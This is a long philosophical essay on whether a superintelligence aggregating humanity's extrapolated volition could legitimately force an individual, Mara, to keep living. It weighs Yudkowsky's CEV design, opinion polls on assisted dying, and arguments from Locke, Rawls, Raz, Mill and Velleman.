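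Arbital applies the model to people instead of theories, using animal protection as an example. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly opposed hurting them should be able to prevent it.

Suppose everyone has an influence budget of 1 to spend across all the questions they care about. On whether people may die if they choose, 99% of people each spend 0.001 against permission and the other 1% each spend 0.5 in favour. The average per person is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 against and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 in favour. Permission wins by about five to one, and the majority would have to spend about five times as much to reverse the result.

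Now suppose that Mara is one of 8 billion people and all the others oppose her. She can't spend more than her whole budget of 1, so the others defeat her once each of them spends more than about 1.25 ten-billionths of a budget. If the budget were a hundred years of a person's time, that would be about four-tenths of a second. Mara would therefore lose even if she spent her whole budget and the others barely cared.

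If each option's chance of being chosen were proportional to its votes and everyone had one vote, her wish would have a one in 8 billion chance. Trading votes might improve her odds, since she has little use for influence over a future she doesn't intend to see and could offer all of it to other people, but she would still have only one person's share to offer.

To win, Mara would need enough other people to spend their budgets as she does. If everyone on the other side spent 0.001 of their budgets, people who spent their entire budgets on permission would win once they made up about one person in a thousand, or roughly 8 million people. It is hard to believe that this could settle whether it is legitimate to keep Mara alive, because her reasons for wanting to die would be the same whether 8 million strangers agreed with her or none did.

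The result also depends on which motion the parliament votes on. If it votes on whether Mara may die, most people have never heard of her and might spend nothing. Ben and twenty of her friends could spend 0.04 each, for a total of 0.84, and she would win by spending 1. If it votes on whether anyone may ever choose to die, strangers will spend something for the sake of their own children, and she loses. Newberry and Ord would leave the choice of motions largely to common sense. That may be good enough for Kira's dinner, but in Mara's case the choice of motion may decide the outcome.

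Bostrom calls the parliament a kind of metaphor that is not literally correct and is somewhat under-determined. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts that the starting point for the parliament's bargaining is badly flawed. According to Arbital, a parliament also can't always protect a minority. If 90% of people gained enough from ruling over artificial people they were free to hurt, they could outweigh even the strong opposition of the other 10%. Kind people who feel strongly, such as Mara's neighbours, could outweigh a minority in the same way.

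### Wanting to live and wanting the option

These calculations assume that the people who want to live would also vote against permission, but many of them might not. Anna may intend to live for ever and still want to be able to stop, in case eternity turns out badly or because a life she could leave feels more like her own. She would then want the same rule as Mara, even though they want different things for themselves.

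Suppose that 40% of people want the option to exist though they never expect to use it, 30% want a ban, and nearly everyone else is indifferent. If each person who cares puts a weight of 0.001 on the question, permission gets an average of 0.0004 across the whole population and the ban gets 0.0003. Mara can't win the vote by herself, but permission wins even if she is the only person in the world who wants to die, because enough people who want to live support it.

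The same people would matter under the 2004 rules, because strong disagreement reduces coherence, whatever the reason for the disagreement. If the figures were reversed, with 40% wanting a ban and 30% wanting the option, the ban would still be far from coherent as long as the 30% felt strongly. Even in case 1, an extrapolated Mara who wanted to live might be one of those who opposed the ban.

### What people think about assisted dying now

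We don't know how many people are like Anna, because there is no good survey on whether a superintelligence should make death impossible. The nearest evidence comes from polls on assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a patient die at the patient's request.

Most people in Britain would allow it in some form. YouGov (2026) surveyed 2,103 adults in January, and 76% said it should be legal in principle, while 14% said it should not. Only 8% opposed it both in principle and in practice. Another 7% opposed it in principle but would accept it in practice "for those who want it". These people come close to Anna's position, because they object to it themselves but don't want to impose their objection on others.

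Americans are more divided. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a survey from the spring of 2025 in which 35% said it was morally wrong for a patient to end their life with a doctor's help. Another 34% called it morally acceptable, and 29% said it was not a moral issue. But people who think something is wrong don't always want to forbid it.

Public support for assisted dying depends heavily on the patient's condition. According to Ipsos' *2 in 3 Britons support legalisation of assisted dying in principle* (2026), 68% of British adults would make it legal for the terminally ill, and 62% for people who are not dying but face unbearable physical suffering. For people who are not dying and whose unbearable suffering is mental or emotional, only 31% were in favour and 43% were against. In a YouGov (2025) poll of UK adults for the Salvation Army, 20% would make it legal for adults whose main reason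 was feeling like a burden, and 61% would not. This caution is reasonable because distress often passes and people who feel like a burden need support.

Mara is not ill or in distress, and nobody regards her as a burden. The closest survey question to her case comes from the Netherlands, which has allowed euthanasia since 2001. *Opvattingen over euthanasie* (2019), a report from the national statistics office, CBS, found that 55% of people would allow euthanasia for someone who was tired of life but physically healthy, while nearly a third were against it.

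None of these surveys shows anything close to the agreement a coherent ban would need. They also don't show broad agreement that someone like Mara should be free to die.

### From present opinion to extrapolated opinion

These figures are weak evidence of what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. One reason is that all the respondents knew the patient would eventually die anyway. People who oppose assisted dying want the patient to live out a natural lifespan. They have not said that anyone should have to live for ever, and many of them might be appalled by the idea.

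People support assisted dying mainly for those who are dying or in severe physical pain, and in Mara's world a superintelligence could presumably cure them. Some supporters might then see no further need for anyone to die.

Some objections would also disappear. In YouGov's January poll, 20% supported assisted dying in principle but opposed it in practice because they didn't think adequate laws were possible. A machine that understood people's minds could tell a settled wish from a passing one and detect pressure from relatives. It might well satisfy people whose only objection was that doctors and judges can't do this reliably.

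Opinion also rises and falls over time. In 1947, when Gallup first asked Americans whether doctors should be allowed to end a patient's life by painless means, 37% were in favour. Support for doctor-assisted suicide, which Gallup asks about separately, rose from a low of 51% to 66% in about a decade. In Rasmussen Reports' *Support for Doctor-Assisted Suicide Declines*, 47% of American adults supported allowing voluntary euthanasia in their state, down from 54% in January 2025, and 21% were undecided.

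It would be more useful to know how people's views change when they hear the arguments, since that is part of what extrapolation is meant to model. Dignity in Dying's *Public opinion on assisted dying* claims that support for changing the law grew and strengthened over the eight weeks of England's first citizens' jury on assisted dying. But Dignity in Dying campaigns for that change, and eight weeks of discussing present-day patients is a very small step towards full reflection about people who don't age.

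Most polls measure how many people hold a view, but coherence also depends on how strongly they hold it. YouGov described to respondents the bill then before Parliament, which covered only patients expected to die within six months, and found that 35% strongly supported it and 8% strongly opposed it. That would favour permission under either the 2004 rules or the parliament, but only for patients who are already dying. All of these surveys come from three wealthy countries, while CEV would extrapolate the volition of everyone on Earth.

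People discussed Mara's problem more directly in an online exchange in 2025. One person worried that a superintelligence might refuse to let anyone have a finite life, because people usually try to prevent suicide and might regard declining to live for ever as a form of it. Another replied that this was not the most likely outcome but not very improbable either, since people already disagree about the rule against suicide and often soften it, for instance by making an exception for a clearly stable wish to die. The second person thought it less than 50% likely that people consciously choosing a machine's values would permanently lock in the strictest version of the rule.

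That is one person's guess about people as they are now. If people, on reflection, kept the exception for a fixed and stable wish, it would cover Mara in case 2. But a chance of somewhat less than half is still large for a rule she could never escape.

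## Whether the group or the individual should decide first

A differently built machine could extrapolate each person separately and let each extrapolated will govern that person's own life. It would never consult Mara's neighbours about her. Anyone who wanted to be guided by a majority could still choose that. Yudkowsky considered this alternative in 2004 and acknowledged the worry behind it, that his own design risked "a tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He thought individual volition might make sense as humanity's eventual arrangement, but he refused to start with it.

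### The one-way hatch

Yudkowsky's main reason for having the group decide first is that people could go from a collective system to an individual one but not back, which he calls "a one-way hatch". The initial dynamic can replace itself, so humanity could use a collective start to set up a system in which everyone governs her own life. If the machine instead starts by carrying out billions of separate volitions, nobody can redesign the rules that fix where one person's volition stops and another's begins, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules is permanent.

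If the programmers started with individuals, they would have to settle in advance who counts as one, and get it right the first time. If they start with the collective of living humans, that population can decide on the next round whether to admit chimpanzees.

This is a good argument against building the whole system out of separate volitions, but a weaker one against protecting Mara. People in an individual system could still pool their decisions by agreement, as the members of a club do, but they could not bind someone who stayed out. The hatch is one-way partly because Mara's neighbours cannot vote her into a rule she rejects, which is the protection she wants. Yudkowsky could answer that this protection would come with every other mistake the programmers made. That is true of a fully individual system, but a collective system that left one question to the person concerned would still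 let humanity redesign everything else.

Humanity could also lose its ability to leave the collective system. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent block and 20% another, there was a real possibility that the majority would vote to take away the minority's say, or ensure that the minority grew up just as selfish as the majority. Humanity can leave only while the collective wants to, so Mara needs the others' permission to leave.

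### Infants and people with dementia

Yudkowsky also asked what a purely individual system would do with minds that cannot want what other people would want for them. Parents expect their six-month-old infant to become an adult, but nothing in the infant's own mind corresponds to that expectation. A machine that developed only what was already in the infant's mind might produce a strange "super-infant" that never became a person like its parents. Someone with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might also have no wish for what the majority would call rescue. The machine would ignore the patient's relatives unless something in the patient's own extrapolated volition gave it a reason to consider them.

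Yudkowsky didn't think the answer was obvious. People in the thirty-second century might see nothing wrong with super-infants. Or humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require every other mind to grow into that range, so a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding how to develop further.

A requirement to grow up first deals with the infants and doesn't affect Mara, who has had an adult mind for nearly four centuries. Dementia is a weaker reason to defer to a majority than it seems, because most people with Alzheimer's disease once had clear wishes about their lives, and a machine could consult those. Other people have to decide for infants and for anyone who has never been able to form such wishes, so individual volition can't be the whole of an initial dynamic. But that is no reason to decide for an adult who can decide for herself.

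Yudkowsky wondered whether an older and wiser mind could voluntarily grow back into the mind of a six-year-old. This question comes closer to Mara's because in both cases a mature person is choosing to give up most of what she has. He called it interesting but considered it a separate question, and left it open.

### Effects without consent

Yudkowsky would once have ruled out even the smallest effect on a person without her consent, but by 2004 he was no longer sure. He had come to think that occasional effects of this kind are "a deep fundamental of human existence" and that removing them would remove much of human nature, including good parts of it. He also thought they give people a reason to care where humanity is heading, because the majority might someday affect them, whereas someone whom others could never affect might as well live in isolation.

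He is right that people can't live together without affecting one another in ways they haven't consented to. Ben can criticise Mara, move away or fall in love with her, and each of these changes her life without her permission. But her death would also affect Ben without his permission. If people have to put up with such effects as part of living together, Ben may have to put up with his grief.

The word "occasional" also matters, because a machine that repairs Mara's body against her will does so every day, and she cannot avoid it. Someone can accept that life includes effects nobody agreed to and still object to this one.

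### Power over oneself

A narrower proposal would still start with the group but add a bill of rights that leaves certain decisions to the individual. Yudkowsky would not write one, because the programmers would be choosing the rights. He tested this position by imagining programmers from al-Qaeda who were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would advise them to extrapolate the volition of all humanity rather than install their own convictions. They would give him the same advice, so he thought he should follow it.

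Yudkowsky's essay includes an exchange with a reader, Christian Rovner, who was uncomfortable with what a majority might do to a minority. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner's morality treated some things as wrong whatever anyone thought of them, but that a machine could learn about inalienable rights only from people who believed in them, and most people might not. He asked whether Rovner wanted a small minority's idea of such a right to have power over him if he didn't share it.

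"Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner answered.

Mara could say the same, since she isn't asking for any say in whether Ben lives. Yudkowsky objected that Rovner had just described an individual system. When Rovner said that libertarians don't impose their will on others, Yudkowsky asked him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Rovner decided that what he would be imposing must be a society in which people can't impose their will on others. He said he thought he understood the point, but it still felt uncomfortable.

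His discomfort seems reasonable. A right to die would impose on Ben only by denying him what he wants for someone else's life, while a ban would take away Mara's decision about her own.

Yudkowsky's later remarks partly support Rovner. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he called himself "strongly individualistic" and recalled that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He hoped a superintelligence would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and finally vanish, but he thought he was not allowed to program any of this into it. Robin Hanson, his opponent in the debate, objected in the comments that a machine built to carry out the results of a procedure still expresses its maker's love of that procedure. Hanson wrote that many people would see the attempt to build it "as an act of war against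 them". Yudkowsky replied that someone who volunteers to split a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it. He also mocked the idea that choosing not to control a person is a way of controlling them.

If that answers Hanson, it also helps Rovner, because Rovner was choosing not to control anyone. There is also more than one way to divide control equally. The programmers could give each of 8 billion people an equal share in one decision about who may die, or they could give each person the whole decision about her own life. Under the first plan, Mara gets one part in 8 billion of the say over her own life and the same share of the say over everyone else's, which she never asked for.

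The remaining difference between the two plans is that people could later move from shared control to individual control but not the other way, and Yudkowsky's case again depends on this. He conceded to Rovner that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design an initial dynamic that allows coercion, and that this argument would not make him right. He preferred the collective because he wasn't sure, and he expected the majority of extrapolated volitions to correct him "with no harm done" if he had misjudged.

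### A bill of rights and a judge with an off switch

Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights himself, but he guessed that humanity would write one into the successor to the initial dynamic. It might bind every later system, even if people changed their minds. He expected the majority to complain then that nobody should have left those rights to a vote. He accepted that complaint in advance because he thought that if he had listed ten rights himself, he would have got at least three wrong.

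That is a strong reason not to write a long list. If each right has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a list of ten has less than a 3% chance of containing no mistakes. One carefully chosen right has a 70% chance of being sound, but those are still poor odds for a rule that nobody could change.

A bill of rights might not help Mara anyway, because it might include a right to life that nobody can give up. Thomas Hobbes took that view of the natural right to self-preservation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). Such a right would normally protect people from being killed or pressed into dying, but if the machine treated it as a duty to stay alive, it would use Mara's own right to stop her from dying.

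Yudkowsky's other safeguard is a person he calls the Last Judge, who looks at the predicted outcome before the machine starts irrevocably and answers yes or no. The judge may stop the process but not adjust it. Yudkowsky wanted someone tolerant for this job because even a very good future would contain things that horrify people today, just as parts of life in 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, including most of those who opposed slavery.

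An off switch is a blunt way to protect one woman, because a judge who foresaw the ban on dying could only accept it or reject the entire future, including its cures for disease. A refusal need not be final, since Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts, each with a different starting design. He would consider it incompetent to go through sixteen designs in search of a good one. Even so, few judges would reject a future that was good for 8 billion people because it was bad for Mara. A judge chosen for being slow to trust his own horror might also distrust it when he saw her pleading to be released. He also looks only once, so he could miss a ban that humanity adopted centuries later.

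### Undoing a death and undoing a ban

It is hard to believe the claim that a mistake about dying could be corrected without harm, whether the mistake was to allow a death or to forbid it. But people can lift a ban and can't undo a death, so a collective that is still unsure has a good reason to make Mara wait.

But ending Mara's compulsory survival doesn't give back the years she has already spent in it. A court that frees a wrongly convicted prisoner can't return his lost years either, though it can compensate him, and he can then enjoy his freedom. Mara's release is her death, so no one can compensate her afterwards for the delay.

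How much this matters depends on the length of the wait. Suppose the machine needs one year to find out what humanity wants. That is a quarter of one percent of Mara's life so far, and it seems a reasonable wait to avoid a fatal mistake. But using the same reasoning again at the end of the year would be a problem.

Suppose that Mara has one chance in 10,000 each year of coming to want to live, and that if she does, she will have a million good years ahead of her. One more year of waiting then adds an expected 100 good years (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000) and about one unwanted year, so waiting seems worthwhile. The figures are the same every year, so the machine keeps making her wait. After a thousand years, about 9.5% of people in her position would have changed their minds. The other 90.5% would have spent all that time waiting, and the calculation would still favour making them wait longer.

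In an ordinary lifespan, this reasoning eventually stops justifying delay. Someone with forty years left would need at least a one-in-forty chance of changing her mind in the coming year for the expected gain to match the harm of making her wait. When life has no natural end, almost any chance is enough to justify waiting another year, so the delay becomes permanent.

The calculation is also no longer about keeping options open. It assumes that happy years for a Mara who may never exist can make up for years that the actual Mara does not want. Someone might defend that trade-off, but they would be appealing to how much good her survival could produce rather than to the irreversibility of death.

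Who can reverse the decision also matters. A ban on dying is reversible for humanity, because people can repeal it whenever they agree to. Mara can't repeal it on her own, so if the others never agree, the ban is as irreversible for her as death would be.

Yudkowsky wrote that initial dynamics "should not start out having already taken one-way steps". That supports a pause before anyone dies by choice, since letting people die would be such a step. It doesn't support a permanent ban, which would itself be a one-way step by the successor. Because he accepts that individual volition could be the final arrangement, the argument about one-way steps can settle who should decide first about Mara's death, but not who should make the final decision.

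### What could entitle the collective to overrule her

The collective's right to make the final decision would have to rest on something else. Philosophers usually discuss this as a question about states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some ask what gives a ruler the right to issue commands that people have a duty to obey, and others ask what justifies the use of force. Mara's case is mostly about force. The machine doesn't need to command her to do anything, since it can keep her alive by repairing her body even if she ignores it.

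One possible ground for CEV's right to rule Mara is that she agreed to it. John Locke held that nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent". John Simmons, a modern follower of Locke, argues that a state may be justified because having it is morally better than having no state, but that it has a right to rule a particular person only if she has actually consented to it. By that standard, CEV could greatly benefit humanity and still have no right to rule Mara. Simmons does not count hypothetical consent, meaning what she would agree to under better conditions.

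Locke also allowed for tacit consent, which some of his followers think people give by living in a country. Mara can't give it that way, because she has nowhere else to go. The machine repairs bodies everywhere, so she could leave its rule only by dying, which it prevents. Perhaps she voted for the ban when she was thirty and afraid of death. That vote would count for something, but it is hard to see how it could bind her for the next ten thousand years with no way to withdraw it.

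In the philosopher David Estlund's theory, a refusal to consent is sometimes invalid. To use this theory against Mara, a defender would first have to show that something is wrong with her refusal, and the fact that she refused doesn't show that.

A defender of the ban might instead argue that the procedure is fair because the machine gives everyone's extrapolated wishes equal consideration. Jean-Jacques Rousseau would not have accepted this, because he thought that citizens must take an active part in justifying their laws and that nobody can represent another person's will. Mara takes no part in CEV, because the machine uses a prediction of what she would want. Yudkowsky saw the collective procedure as temporary and expected direct voting to replace it once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

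Even a real vote might not give the group authority over whether Mara dies. People need a common decision about which side of the road to drive on, and a fair vote is a good way to make it, since those who lose can't sensibly drive on the other side. But a fair vote on whom Mara marries would have no authority over her, because people don't need a common decision about that. They don't need one about her death either, since everyone else can go on living whatever she does.

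John Rawls proposed a more demanding standard, under which political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Officials have to defend those essentials without relying on a disputed religion or philosophy of life. That would exclude "life is sacred" as a justification for the ban, but allow reasons that Mara can accept, such as the danger that someone dies by mistake or under pressure from relatives. Those reasons support waiting periods and careful checks, but they no longer support holding her once she has passed every check.

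Some of Rawls's successors, such as Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, require only that reasonable people can agree on a decision, each for their own reasons. Mara rejects the ban. A defender could still satisfy either version by classing everyone who wants to die as unreasonable. But nothing in case 2 suggests that distress has impaired Mara's judgment, as it does in many present-day crises. Calling her unreasonable because she rejects the ban would assume what the defender has to prove.

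### Joseph Raz's test

The remaining ground for the machine's rule is that it is good for her. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended the best-known theory of this kind in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). He asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answered that a legitimate authority serves the people under it.

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, breaks the theory into three conditions. Following the authority's directives must help a person act on the reasons she already has better than she otherwise would. The authority must reach those directives by trying to weigh the reasons that apply to her. And on the matter in question, it must be better for her to act on the right reasons than to decide for herself.

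Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well, and has no interest in the toys, does better to follow the board's rule than to work out a policy herself. If she did care about the toys, and deciding for herself were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might have no authority over her on this question, even if it knew more about marinas than she did.

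In case 1, a machine that knows far more than Mara could easily improve how well she acts on her reasons. Case 2 protects her less than it seems to because, in Raz's view, reasons are facts that hold whether or not anyone believes in them. A defender could therefore claim that Mara has a reason to live that even full reflection failed to show her. The defender would then have to explain how a machine that learns what matters from human volitions found this reason, and why other people's volitions are better evidence about her life than her own.

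The requirement to weigh Mara's reasons is a serious obstacle for a collective will. Ben's grief may well be a reason for her to stay alive, since she cares about him, and an authority that served her would take it into account. But other people's preferences don't become her reasons just because 8 billion people share them. A machine that kept her alive because those people agreed would be serving them, even if she happened to benefit.

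Whether to end one's life after 400 years also seems to fall under the exception for decisions that people should make for themselves, if anything does. Raz thought that autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world", because their projects, commitments and relationships partly determine what is valuable in their lives. A defender can answer that death destroys autonomy, since a dead person can't decide anything. That is a powerful reason to stop someone from giving up decades of choices in one terrible night, but a weaker reason to stop Mara, because every choice the machine preserves for her is part of a life that she has already decided, after long thought, to end.

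Placani points out that people may have no common measure for comparing the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for oneself. If Mara can't tell which matters more here, she can't know whether the machine has authority over her. On Raz's view, this counts against the machine's authority, because he wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable". Kirby finds other passages in Raz that conflict with this requirement. He argues that Raz needs it to say that people who obey an authority still rely on their own judgment, but has to drop it to defend a government that promotes a good life among citizens with false beliefs about what is good.

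The defender of compulsory survival needs a theory of legitimacy that doesn't require anyone to be able to tell whether a decision is legitimate. Yudkowsky guessed that a CEV would harm humanity by arguing with people or even displaying its reasoning, because people should invent their own philosophies instead of asking their volitions for answers. A machine that followed this advice would hold Mara for centuries without letting her check whether it was entitled to. Fabienne Peter has objected to theories on which a decision could be legitimate although nobody was in a position to judge that it was. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* grants that her demand for someone to be in that position is plausible at first sight.

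Raz's critics doubt that passing his test would be enough. Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that the test supplies "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. If Mara would eat better by obeying her neighbour, that gives her a reason to listen to him at mealtimes, but it doesn't give him a right to her obedience. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* (2003), finds the test inadequate for political authorities in particular. The test was also designed for directives that people follow, so even if a machine passed it, this would show only that Mara ought to obey if the machine told her to stay alive, and forcing her would need a further argument.

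### A machine with no moral authority

Yudkowsky's statement that a CEV "has no moral authority" doesn't quite settle the matter in Mara's favour, because he made it to defend his freedom to disagree with the machine. Raz's theory is about what people have to do, and people can have to obey a decision they are free to disagree with. A citizen, for example, may think a tax law is foolish and still have a duty to pay the tax.

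But his reason applies to more than opinions. He described a CEV as something that humans conceived and built, and that reflects humanity "in an odd but useful way". On that description it is a tool, and a tool has no rights over anyone. If it keeps Mara alive, the right to do so must belong to the people whose wishes it carries out, and Ben does not gain a right over her life just because a machine has added his wish to billions of others.

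Yudkowsky also did not believe that every coherent wish should be granted. Asked whether his moral philosophy told him to want whatever everyone else wanted, he said no. He would decline to help people get some things even if they coherently wanted them, and he thought it proper for a CEV to decline too. He did not list those things. Whether compulsory survival is one of them depends on what objections people could raise to Mara's wish besides the number of people who oppose it.

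## Reasons for refusing a well-considered wish to die

In case 2, Mara knows every relevant fact, has thought about her choice for as long as anyone could ask, and still wants to die. Soft paternalism gives no reason to stop her, because the choice is voluntary. Anyone who wants to keep her alive needs an objection that she could fully understand without changing her mind. The most natural one is that her death would hurt other people.

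### Grief and dependence

The philosopher J. David Velleman writes in *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999) that "a tumor rarely invades a region smaller than an extended family". When he had cancer, he was never sure whether he or his family would suffer more if he died. Ben has known Mara for three hundred years and would grieve for her for a long time, so he can fairly deny that her death concerns only her.

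People usually cite John Stuart Mill against refusing a wish like Mara's. *On Liberty* (1859) holds that a person doesn't have to answer to society for actions that concern only her own interests, but that society may restrain actions that damage other people's interests if it needs to for its own protection. If Ben's grief counts as damage, Mill's principle seems to let society stop Mara.

But Mill denies that damage to others is always enough to justify interference. Someone who wins a competitive examination gains from the losers' disappointment, and society gives the losers no right to be spared it unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Ben's loss would be far worse, but he too would lose something he was never entitled to. He has Mara's company because she gives it, and if she moved to another continent and never wrote, he couldn't have her brought back. Mill also warns against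 running someone else's life on the pretext that her affairs are one's own, and although he was thinking of husbands and fathers, a friend can do this too.

A ban might not give Ben what he wants, either. The machine can repair Mara's body, but it can't make her enjoy his visits unless it also controls her mind. She might refuse for the next thousand years to see anyone who had wanted the ban.

The fact that others depend on a person who wants to die is a better reason to refuse the wish than the grief his death would cause. Mill thought it was not tyrannical to force a father to support his children, by compulsory labour if nothing else worked. He also held that someone who encourages others to build their plans around him takes on obligations that "may possibly be overruled, but cannot be ignored".

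Suppose Mara has a six-year-old daughter. Other people could feed and house the girl, but they couldn't replace her mother, and waiting twelve years for her to grow up would add only 3% to the life Mara has already lived. It seems reasonable to require Mara to wait. But the daughter's claim weakens as she grows up, so it can't justify a permanent ban, and it doesn't apply to people without young children.

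Mill's main example of an obligation between adults is marriage. He didn't think a husband or wife had to stay no matter how unhappy it made them. He thought the other person's reliance should make little difference to the legal freedom to leave but a great difference to whether leaving is right. On that view, Mara might seriously wrong Ben by dying without warning or saying goodbye, and he could blame her for it, but he would have no right to make her stay.

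### The slavery contract

Another of Mill's arguments seems to count against Mara. He approved of the law's refusal to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because respect for freedom can't require that a man "should be free not to be free". Mill argued that we leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and this man would be using his liberty once to give up all later use of it.

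Death ends a person's liberty more completely than slavery does, since a slave may escape or be freed. Mill added that his reasons applied far beyond slavery. A defender of the ban can therefore say that Mara is asking for the freedom to end her freedom, and that people who value freedom do not have to grant it.

Part of Mill's reasoning doesn't apply to death, however. He treats a person's voluntary choice as evidence that she finds the result at least endurable, and her staying is further evidence as long as she can leave. A slave has to stay whether he can endure it or not. The slavery contract is objectionable because it traps him later on the basis of his earlier consent. Nobody is trapped after Mara's death, whereas compulsory survival holds her in a life she can't leave, so her being alive no longer shows that she can endure it.

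A court that refuses to enforce a slavery contract lets the man walk away and doesn't confine anyone. The equivalent for Mara would be refusing to enforce a promise to die. If she had agreed to die on a certain day and changed her mind that morning, nobody should hold her to it. Mill thought people should have some freedom to withdraw from almost any agreement that isn't about money. That freedom protects Mara's right to go on living if she chooses to, but it doesn't let anyone else make that choice for her.

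Mill's treatment of risk makes it hard for the defender to justify force on the ground that Mara's death would be the last use of her liberty. If a bridge is merely dangerous and a calm adult wants to cross it, Mill says others should warn her and then let her decide. She would lose all her future liberty if the bridge collapsed, but Mill would let her take that chance, so the loss of future liberty can't be enough on its own to justify stopping someone.

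### The harm of being offered a choice

Velleman's earlier essay *Against the Right to Die* (1992) raises a more serious problem, because it concerns people who want to live. He argues that even if patients never chose death by mistake, a right to die would harm some of those who never use it.

Velleman draws on the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin to explain how having an option can leave a person worse off. A night cashier who can't open the safe is better off than one who can, because robbers have no reason to threaten him. In Velleman's own example, someone who hasn't been invited to dinner can stay away without refusing, but once invited she has to come or refuse. Asking her first whether she would like an invitation would put her in the same position.

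Most people now go on living without anyone regarding it as their decision. Velleman thinks that once they have a right to die, others will see them as alive by choice and may expect reasons. He imagines someone arriving at the office each morning and feeling obliged to explain why he has chosen not to kill himself.

The pressure would be worst for people who are ill or dependent. A patient may think his life is worth living but doubt that the relatives who pay for his care agree. If he can't justify staying alive, he may lose their respect, and their company may be most of what makes his life good. He might then be better off accepting death, although he would have been better off still if nobody had offered it. Velleman compares this to a society obsessed with honour, in which a ban on duelling protects men who would otherwise have to fight to keep their standing. He objects to giving people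 the choice because it harms them, not because they can't be trusted with it.

On this argument, letting Mara die would also harm Anna. At present nobody asks Anna why she is still alive at 350, but people might start asking if Mara were allowed to die.

How much pressure she would feel depends on her society. Velleman's argument relies on sickness, expensive care and contempt for dependence, and Mara's world has no sickness. A superintelligence could presumably provide for everyone, so Anna's family would have little to gain from her death. But other pressures might develop if people came to admire those who end their lives at a graceful moment, or to resent the very old for keeping the best positions.

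For people living now, the danger of being pressured to die is a reason for strong protection. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered this danger in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020*. Experts told the court that Dutch care homes openly offer assisted dying, and that some elderly people near the border had moved to homes in Germany as a result. They also said that in Oregon the cost of assisted suicide can be covered when some treatments for terminal illness are not. The court found no scientific proof that such services put old and ill people under pressure, but it accepted that lawmakers could reasonably fear this.

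The same hearing produced evidence that the option can help people who don't use it. One of the ill people who brought the case said that an association's promise of assistance had helped him accept his illness and carry on living. Experts in psychiatry and suicide research confirmed that knowing about the option can, at least to a limited extent, keep people from suicide. Anna may be like this man or like the dinner guest, and nobody can tell in advance how many people would be like either.

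Velleman also limits his own argument. Patients can refuse medical treatment, and having that option may harm some of them as much as having the option of euthanasia. He thinks society has to tolerate this harm because people have a right not to be drugged, punctured or irradiated against their will. The machine in Mara's world works on her body against her will. If this violates the same right, then by Velleman's reasoning the harm to Anna can't justify continuing it. He adds that if he believed in a moral right to end one's life, he wouldn't consider arguments about side effects at all.

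### A person's worth and her benefits

In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, Velleman explains why he doesn't believe in that right. The essay begins with a philosopher waving his cigarette as he defends his right to a shorter but more enjoyable life. Velleman, who was just starting chemotherapy, felt insulted, and he tries to work out why.

J. David Velleman accepts that we should generally defer to a person about what is good for her, even when she is mistaken, but he denies that she may therefore end her life when it stops being good for her. He adopts Stephen Darwall's analysis, on which what is good for a person is what it would be rational to want for her sake. Her good therefore matters only because she matters, just as a means is worth caring about only if the end is. He concludes that no benefit to her can outweigh her own worth, which Immanuel Kant called dignity, because without that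 worth the benefit wouldn't matter. In his view, someone who ends her life because it is no longer rewarding treats herself as something to be exchanged for relief.

This objection fits case 2 well because better information wouldn't answer it. Even if Mara is right that more life wouldn't benefit her, Velleman would say she had asked the wrong question. He also thinks her opinion of her own worth carries no more weight than anyone else's, because each person has this kind of worth as one person among others. He compares the case to selling oneself into slavery, which he thinks nobody may do, even for a price that would leave them better off.

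Frances Kamm, another philosopher, holds instead that a right to life gives a person a protected choice between living and dying, without any duty to live. She thinks that even if being a person is an honour, someone whose life consists of unbearable pain could decline it. Velleman replies that dignity isn't a benefit that people receive, so they can't decline it.

Velleman does allow some deaths, arguing that respecting something does not always mean preserving it. Honour guards, for example, destroy tattered flags out of respect. He thinks a person's death may be justified when her ability to reason and set her own goals is failing irretrievably. Unbearable pain can have this effect, because it leaves her unable to aim at anything except relief. He therefore agrees with Kamm that death may be justified in her example, though for a different reason.

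None of these exceptions covers Mara, because she is healthy and thinks clearly. Velleman would help people to die when they are "in the twilight of" their autonomy, and the better Mara shows that she has thought her decision through, the less she resembles them. This is consistent with his theory, but it would be strange to explain to her.

Mara might avoid Velleman's objection in another way. He condemns suicide committed to gain a benefit or escape a harm, and her reason may be neither. If she believes that a human life should have an ending, and that hers has reached the right one, it isn't obvious what she is exchanging herself for. Velleman could reply that a well-shaped life is one more benefit. Who is right may depend on how Mara thinks about her life, which she knows better than he does.

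Even if Mara's decision is wrong, it doesn't follow that anyone may stop her. Velleman says that he doesn't snatch cigarettes out of people's mouths, and he isn't sure that he would forcibly prevent a suicide solely because it was immorally self-destructive. He is much surer that helping is wrong. His argument therefore gives people a reason not to help Mara die, but it is a weak basis for making her live.

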